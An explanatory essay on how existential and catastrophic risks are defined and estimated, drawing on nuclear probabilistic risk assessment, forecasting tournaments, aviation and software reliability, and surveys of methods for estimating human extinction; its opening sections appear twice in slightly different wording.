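# Frameworks for assessing existential risk, and whether they can guide personal decisions

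## What is an existential risk, and what must a framework for assessing one do?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Candidates that researchers discuss include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI (today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors). A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. The 1918 influenza was a global catastrophe from which the world recovered. It killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, according to estimates reviewed in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025).

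Formal methods for estimating and managing such risks exist, and engineers have used some of them on nuclear reactors for half a century. Few of them yet apply to advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Formal methods can help a person decide how to save, where to live or what work to do, but only to a limited extent.

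### Why the definition changes the number

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Congress adopted it in the U.S. Code (2022), which defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) gives reasons to think this is too narrow, because some futures would be comparably bad even if people survived: a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, or climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed. Greaves also points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe.

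The wider definition includes these, but it is harder to apply. Anyone can in principle check whether a species has died out, but nobody living a year after a global dictatorship took power could be sure that it was permanent. This is one reason Greaves considers definitions based on the loss of expected value, or of potential, at the time of the event. Defining "potential" also requires some view of what a good future would contain. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the complaint that Bostrom's own idea of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans with technology, and that most people would not share it.

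Sources also disagree on the threshold for a global catastrophic risk. One proposal sets it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths.

Estimates of risk depend heavily on which outcome the question names. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe here meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The catastrophe estimate was therefore about three times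 the extinction estimate among experts, and nine times among superforecasters. Neither estimate measures existential risk in the wide sense, which includes outcomes that could involve few deaths, such as a permanent dictatorship.

A lower threshold for harm produces more alarming headlines. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the panel put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years at 10% or more, assuming no new safeguards. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause. The figures are worrying, but they are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

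For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, though they may live in comfort. They separate these because it is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could kill everyone. People live far apart in very different circumstances, and some might adapt. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

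### The three parts of a risk

Much of modern risk analysis starts from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. The two analysts, who worked on nuclear safety, treated a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk *is* the whole set of these triplets:

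*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}

An analyst can sort the lines by severity and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst, to get a curve that shows the chance of at least a given level of damage. A framework that produces one number for "the risk of AI" leaves out most of this information.

Critics of an early reactor study objected that the true list of scenarios is endless, any written list is finite, and the danger may lie in something nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding an "other" category with its own probability. They noted that we always have some evidence about that probability, since nothing in the category has happened yet. This evidence has some value for reactors of a settled design with years of operation behind them. The objection applies with greater force to AI, because its abilities change from year to year. That makes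 the lack of past events much weaker evidence, and most of the probability may belong in the "other" category.

Filling in the list is risk assessment, and deciding what to do about it is risk management. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, insists on keeping the two separate. The assessment should rest on facts and ignore what the decision maker would like to be true, while the decision also takes in costs, benefits and the decision maker's attitude to risk. For a homeowner in an earthquake zone, to use her example, the frequency and severity of earthquakes are matters of fact, but how much to spend on a stronger house depends on the owner's means and tolerance for risk. Two neighbours could agree on every probability, choose differently, and both be reasonable. When people mix the steps, a common error is to adjust the estimate to support something they badly want, such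 as having children or quitting a job.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that the decision is always which option to take. They reasoned that a rational person takes on a risk only for the benefit that comes with it, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if a safer option offers the same benefit.

### What a probability means here

"Probability" can mean a frequency, which is how often an outcome turns up in repeated trials, or a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is, given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick used a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons to tie degrees of belief to frequencies. They assigned the value 0.632 to the confidence a person has, before a blind draw, that the coupon's number will be 632 or less. People can use the same scale for an event that will happen once or never, such as a particular horse winning tomorrow.

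Every probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is of this second kind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages summarize expert belief rather than real-world frequencies. Such numbers can still be useful. Kaplan and Garrick answered the complaint that there is too little data to use probability by arguing that probability is needed precisely when data is lacking.

They also claimed that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. That standard seems to me too hopeful to rely on for existential risk.

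## What is an existential risk, and what must a framework for assessing one do?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Candidates that researchers discuss include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their expected successors). A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The 1918 influenza was a global catastrophe from which the world recovered. It killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, according to estimates reviewed in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025).

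Formal methods for estimating and managing such risks exist, and engineers have used some of them on nuclear reactors for half a century. Few of them apply to advanced AI yet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. These methods offer real but limited help to a person deciding how to save, where to live or what work to do.

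### Why the definition changes the number

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is human extinction. In 2022, Congress defined existential risk this way, as the possibility of human extinction (U.S. Code 2022). *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives two reasons to doubt this definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. The definition also leaves out futures that would be comparably bad even though people survive, such as those in which a nuclear war permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, or climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

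The wider definition includes these cases but is harder to apply. Anyone can in principle check whether a species has died out, but a year after a global dictatorship took power, nobody could be sure that it was permanent. Greaves therefore also considers definitions based on the loss of expected value, or of potential, when the event occurs. Defining "potential" requires some view of what a good future would contain. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the complaint that Bostrom's own idea of a desirable future owes much to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and that most people would probably not share that idea.

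The threshold for a global catastrophic risk also varies between definitions. One proposal sets it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths.

A forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 shows the effect. The participants were experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The figure for catastrophe was about three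 times the figure for extinction among experts and nine times among superforecasters, because the outcomes were different. Neither figure measures existential risk in the wide sense, since a permanent dictatorship could arrive with few deaths.

A lower threshold for catastrophe produces more alarming headlines. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the panel put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years at 10% or more, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. But the scale counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single large hurricane can cause a loss that large. The figures are worrying, but they are only loosely related to the risk of extinction.

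For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. In the last, people lose any real influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, though they might still live in comfort. The paper separates these outcomes because it is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could kill everyone, since people live far apart in very different circumstances and some might adapt. To show that AI could cause extinction, one has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and evidence for one step does not establish the next.

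### The three parts of a risk

The standard account of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. The two analysts, who worked on nuclear safety, treated a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

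*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}

An analyst can sort the lines by severity and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve that shows the chance of at least a given level of damage. A single number for "the risk of AI" leaves out most of this information.

Critics of an early reactor study objected that no written list can cover the endless possible scenarios, so the danger may lie in one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and proposed adding a line for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. They observed that we always have one piece of evidence about that line, which is that nothing on it has happened yet. This is some reassurance for reactors that have run for years, but much weaker reassurance for AI, whose abilities change from one year to the next. The objection therefore applies more strongly to AI, and much of the probability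 may belong on the "other" line.

Filling in the list is risk assessment, and deciding what to do about it is risk management. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the two must be kept separate. The assessment should rest on facts and ignore the decision maker's preferences; the decision then takes into account costs, benefits and attitude to risk. One of her examples is a homeowner in an earthquake zone. The frequency and severity of earthquakes are matters of fact, but how much to spend on a stronger house depends on the owner's means and tolerance for risk. Two neighbours could agree on every probability and still reasonably make different choices. When people mix the two steps, their preferences distort the estimate, as when somebody who badly wants children, or a reason to quit a job, adjusts the probability to support that choice.

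Kaplan and Garrick add that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person accepts a risk only for its benefits, and even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely.

### What a probability means here

People use "probability" to mean either a frequency, which is how often an outcome turns up in repeated trials, or a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick tied degrees of belief to frequencies with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They assigned the value 0.632 to a person's confidence, before a blind draw, that the coupon will bear the number 632 or less. Anyone can use the same scale for an event that will happen once or never, such as a particular horse winning tomorrow.

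Probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI are of this second kind. Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. Such numbers can still be useful. Kaplan and Garrick answered the complaint that there is too little data to use probability by saying that a lack of data is exactly when probability is needed.

They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same probability, but this is hard to rely on in this field. A degree of belief starts from a prior, the confidence a person has before looking at the evidence, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising it as evidence comes in. In most sciences, enough evidence accumulates that the prior hardly matters. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential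 Hazards* that the evidence here is so sparse that the prior still matters a great deal. Two careful people can therefore read the same papers and still assign very different probabilities.

Uncertainty can also come from randomness in the world, like the throw of a fair die (aleatory uncertainty), or from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The first thinks of AI development as a draw from a basket in which one coupon in ten is fatal. The second thinks the technology is either certain to end in disaster or perfectly safe, and gives the first possibility 10%. Research could resolve only the second person's uncertainty in advance. Paté-Cornell explains that statistics generally deals only with aleatory uncertainty, while probability as degree of belief can cover both kinds. Most of the uncertainty about advanced AI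 looks epistemic.

### An event that leaves no record

The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that predictions of apocalypse are “not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once”. A shortage of cases is only part of what makes such predictions hard to test.

A long record without accidents is usually evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a group of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The probability of that record would be about 1 in 23,000 if the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 100 per reactor-year, and about 90% if it were 1 in 10,000, so the record is strong evidence for the lower figure. The same reasoning fails for human extinction, because any record that somebody is alive to read contains no extinctions, whether the annual chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Given that there is a reader, the record is equally likely under both hypotheses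 and can't help us choose between them. Beard and colleagues discuss this effect as the "anthropic shadow". Catastrophes that would have prevented today's observers from existing are missing from the history those observers study, however likely the catastrophes were.

The anthropic shadow does not hide near misses and smaller disasters, so analysts can learn from them. Advanced AI poses a further problem because it is new, and even a perfect history of the last hundred thousand years would contain nothing like it.

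### Expected value

To compare options under uncertainty, analysts often multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The total is the expected value. Suppose that some hazard had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths a year

On this measure the hazard is as bad as a disease that kills 8,000 people every year. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to equate the two, because an unlikely disaster is clearly not the same as a steady loss, and Paté-Cornell notes that the average is not enough for a decision maker who gives extra weight to the extremes. The measure also leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Including future generations makes the total vastly larger, so, as Greaves observes, even a tiny reduction in the probability could plausibly score very highly. The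 probability is the weak point of the calculation, since for an unprecedented event it is not unusual for the estimate to be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the expected deaths would rise to 80,000 a year.

### What to ask of a framework

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates and judged the methods behind them on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. Someone who wants to act on an estimate does not need the method to be accessible, because others have already done the work, but does need a way to check that work.

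A framework should use evidence from every relevant field and take in new evidence without starting over. It should state its uncertainty, because a reader given only "10%" can't tell whether the analyst would be surprised by 1% or by 40%. It should also be checkable. No one could check a forecast of extinction after it came true, so people have to check its parts instead, such as shorter-term predictions that can fail and steps in the reasoning that an outsider can dispute. Lastly, it should be able to change a decision. If every figure in the stated range leads to the same choice, the calculation has added nothing to that choice, however rigorous it was.

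It matters a good deal who is making the choice. A government can act on the hazard itself through laws, treaties and spending. U.S. law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to help coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to Congress every ten years, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out such an assessment at RAND, a policy research organisation. A company that builds AI decides what to train and release, and it collects the revenue, but much of the harm would fall on others. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to developers and governing bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to them.

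One person has neither kind of control. Paté-Cornell's homeowner can at least reinforce the house, but there is no equivalent against extinction. That leaves two kinds of personal decision, which require different information. The first is how to plan one's own life around the risk, including savings, children and where to live. For these plans, the timing of a disaster matters as much as its probability, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity may matter as much as one that kills everybody, because the planner would probably have to live through it. The second is how to try to reduce the risk, through one's work or donations. A saver wants to know the chance that the money will be useless by 2050, while a donor needs to know how much a given sum would change that chance, which even a very good estimate of the chance doesn't show.

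## How do engineers estimate the risk of accidents too rare to observe?

In the early 1970s, no American power reactor of the usual water-cooled type had ever melted its fuel, so nobody could say from experience how likely a meltdown was. The country expected to have about a hundred of these reactors by 1980. Engineers estimated the risk using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They counted smaller failures, such as pumps that did not start and valves that stuck, and calculated how often enough of these would coincide to cause a meltdown.

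In 1953, General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and its head of statistics there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes that analysts could examine separately. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces the idea to this proposal, but reports that the company conceded eight months later that it could not get realistic figures this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

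In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials saw that this was absurd and blamed much of the error on the difficulty of accounting for several parts failing from the same cause. By then the nuclear industry had begun to borrow a better technique, the fault tree, from the Minuteman missile programme.

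### A worked example

Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once in a hundred years on average. It still needs power to pump cooling water, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down. It has two backup diesel generators. Either can power the pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100.

An event tree starts from the loss of the grid and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard can work or fail:

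| First generator | Second generator | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.0099 | Safe |
| Fails | Works | 0.000099 | Safe |
| Fails | Fails | 0.000001 | Accident |

The last line is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one accident per million years.

If nobody has enough data on how often a whole generator fails, engineers can estimate the probability with a fault tree. The analyst starts with the failure, "this generator delivers no power", and works backward to its possible causes. The engine might not start (probability 0.005), the fuel line might be blocked (0.003), or a technician might have left a switch off (0.002). Any one of these is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and, because the probabilities are small, can add them to get about 0.01. An AND gate joins events that must all happen. The failure "no backup power" requires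 both generators to fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is only correct if the failures are independent. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that both fail because of the same faulty maintenance, which is a common-cause failure. Suppose that 10% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then:

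shared cause: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

separate causes: (0.90 × 0.01)² = 0.000081

total: 0.001081

Multiplying this by the 0.01 chance of losing the grid gives one accident in about 92,500 years, about eleven times the earlier rate. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so buying a third identical generator barely helps. It would reduce the rate to one accident in 100 million years if failures were independent, but only to about one in 100,000 years if a tenth of failures disable all three machines. The owner would do better to buy a different model and put it in another building. The result also depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is often the one with the least data behind it.

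### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale PRA was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They used event trees to set out thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems on each path would fail. They then used a computer to estimate the harm from 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

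They put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for a hundred reactors. They estimated that meltdowns were more likely than experts had expected but less harmful, and that the most likely kind would kill nobody. An accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen once in a million years across all hundred plants. The executive summary gave the same figure for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American town or city.

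Comparisons like this made the report famous and controversial. After complaints in Congress that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, the Commission appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The summary had presented accident probabilities as accurate to within a factor of five either way. The reviewers blamed thin data, a weak treatment of common-cause failures, and some incorrect statistical methods. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

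Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire burned through cables and disabled many safety systems at once, but the staff found other ways to keep the fuel cool.

Two of the criticisms apply to any framework for existential risk. Lewis and colleagues found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly. They also argued that, since no list of scenarios is complete, an analyst can at most show with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. Rasmussen's team had claimed such assurance based on more than 20 years of reactor experience and a good knowledge of how fuel melts. A similar claim about a new technology needs other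 grounds.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. The industry's defenders did not change their view. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the electricity companies' research institute, argued that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4.

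### Other ways to lay out a danger

Engineers often combine a fault tree and an event tree in a bow-tie diagram. The event they fear, such as a gas leak, goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers are drawn across the lines that connect them, with maintenance and pressure valves on the left and alarms and evacuation on the right. The diagram is easy to read and quickly shows when several lines depend on the same barrier or the same supervisor.

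Trees and bow-ties work best when accidents start with something breaking. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander, most probably because the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, the sensors and the software had all worked as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant for accidents of this kind. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then maps who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, such as "engines off", the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst then works out how each dangerous case could arise. STPA can find dangers that a fault tree misses, but it gives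 no probabilities, so analysts can't use it to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. After the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, British law began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms. The method's weakness is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) adds that a safety case does not try to cover every scenario, and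 proposes using risk models as evidence within it.

### From a number to a decision

Rasmussen's team declined to say whether the risk they had calculated was acceptable. Regulators have to decide that, generally by setting a limit.

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in 114,155 aircraft-years. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit comes from a target of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 kinds of failure that could cause such an accident, so each kind must occur less than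 once per billion hours.

Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), no single failure should prevent safe flight and landing, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. Such a rule protects against errors in the estimated probabilities, but not against errors in deciding which failures are catastrophic. Boeing classed a malfunction of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. This classification allowed the software to rely on a single sensor. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

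Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses an upper and a lower limit for the yearly risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It considers a risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, generally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it asks operators to do little more. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

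Suppose a plant exposes each of 100 people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, and a new barrier would halve that risk for 20 years. The barrier would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £200,000. A barrier that cost £300,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British duty would probably require it. The duty would not require one that cost £5 million. The answer can also depend on the plant's age. Bampton (2025) notes that it may not be reasonably practicable to fit an existing plant with a measure that every new one must have.

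These limits give some idea of the scale of existential risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 1,300 a year for each person alive, roughly eight times the British limit for the public. The superforecasters' 1% comes to about 1 in 7,800 a year, which is still slightly over the limit. The comparison is loose, since the forecasts covered every cause of extinction, while HSE's limits apply to a particular workplace or plant. The limits also concern one person's chance of dying, and HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It suggests that an accident killing 50 or more should happen less than once in 5,000 years, but no comparable convention exists for one that kills everybody.

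### How the estimates have fared

NASA began using fault trees in the 1960s but moved away from them because the resulting estimates were so uncertain. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He remarked that, by the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

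NASA then went back to PRA, and a 1995 study estimated the risk at about 1 in 130 per flight. The fleet retired in 2011 after losing two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to determine the true rate precisely, and it could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550. But they do rule out the managers' figure, which would have made two losses about a one-in-a-million event. The 1995 estimate was far more accurate than the managers' figure, but it was made after dozens of flights and one disaster. In 2011, NASA analysts who knew of hazards their predecessors had missed estimated the risk on the earliest flights at around 1 in 10.

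The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year predicts one meltdown. Leaving aside some smaller fuel-melting accidents at early reactors, there have been five meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The three at Fukushima shared a cause, much as in the worked example, because the earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. If all five had been independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. Counting Fukushima as one accident leaves three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%, which is some evidence against the estimate but does not refute it.

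Judging the study by all the world's reactors is also somewhat unfair, because Rasmussen's team examined two American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no close equivalent in the United States. American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and at the predicted rate there was about a 22% chance of at least one. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, later judged the study's frequencies "more or less right", according to Bartel. The American record is consistent with that view, but also with a rate several times higher. The extremely small figures have done worst. The NRC's *NUREG-1150*, a later study of five plants, warns readers to treat meltdown frequencies below 1 in 100,000 a year with caution, because the analysis may have left something out.

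### Useful even when the total is wrong

The best defence of PRA is that its ranking of weak points matters more than its estimate of total risk. An error that inflates every figure by a factor of five doesn't change the ranking. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one type of reactor was a problem with check valves, which stop water from flowing backward. According to Lewis and colleagues, the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. To justify the repair, engineers only needed to know that the valves contributed more to the risk than other parts did, not the exact chance of a meltdown.

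The study had also warned that small coolant leaks and operator mistakes were important sources of risk, while regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks. The reviewers complained in 1978 that the Commission had not acted on this. At Three Mile Island the next year, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape while the control panel indicated it was closed. The operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". PRA came back into favour within a few years, and regulators now used it to find faults rather than to reassure the public.

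In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a colleague analysed the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles for NASA and found that about 15% of them accounted for about 85% of the risk. They also drew attention to insulation that could fall from the fuel tank and strike the heat shield. In 2003 a piece of that insulation hit the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry. The analysis had identified this kind of danger but not the exact accident, since the insulation struck a panel on the wing's front edge rather than a tile.

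This defence has a limit, because a scenario missing from the list can't be ranked. A ranking is also more useful to an engineer, who can replace a valve, than to someone deciding whether to move away from the plant, who needs to know the total risk.

### What testing cannot show

When hardware accidents are too rare to observe, engineers can often estimate the risk by testing the parts. Two papers from 1993 explain why this doesn't work for software that must be extremely reliable. The first was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

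Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that someone who knows almost nothing about a program beforehand, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify moderate confidence that the program will run for another thousand, but almost no confidence that it will run for another billion. Stronger claims need evidence beyond the test, such as a proof or long experience with very similar systems.

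Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. A second generator can take over when the first wears out, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes and fails on the same input, so engineers have tried having separate teams write their own versions. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving that two versions are independent enough for a one-in-a-billion target would take about as much testing as proving directly that the system meets the target.

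Airliners have flown on critical software for decades with a good safety record. Aviation regulators ask for evidence of how carefully the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked the software, rather than for its failure rate. That approach assumes engineers can say in advance what the program should do and how it might go wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is a poor fit for AI systems operating in open-ended settings.

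## Which methods have been used to estimate the chance of human extinction?

Most estimates of the chance of human extinction come from methods much cruder than a reactor study. The fullest survey of them, by Beard and colleagues, covers 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the methods into ten groups and rated each group on their four criteria, from very low to high. The ratings are informal judgements, and they were less sure of some than of others. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* sets them out roughly as follows:

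| Method | Rigour | Treatment of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
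| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that weight some experts more | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. It can represent dependence between parts of a system much better than an ordinary fault tree can, and an analyst can update it as evidence arrives. In structured elicitation, experts follow a set procedure, such as giving an estimate, reading one another's reasons and then revising the estimate. Prediction markets let people bet on an outcome, which is a problem for extinction because nobody who bet that it would happen could collect the winnings.

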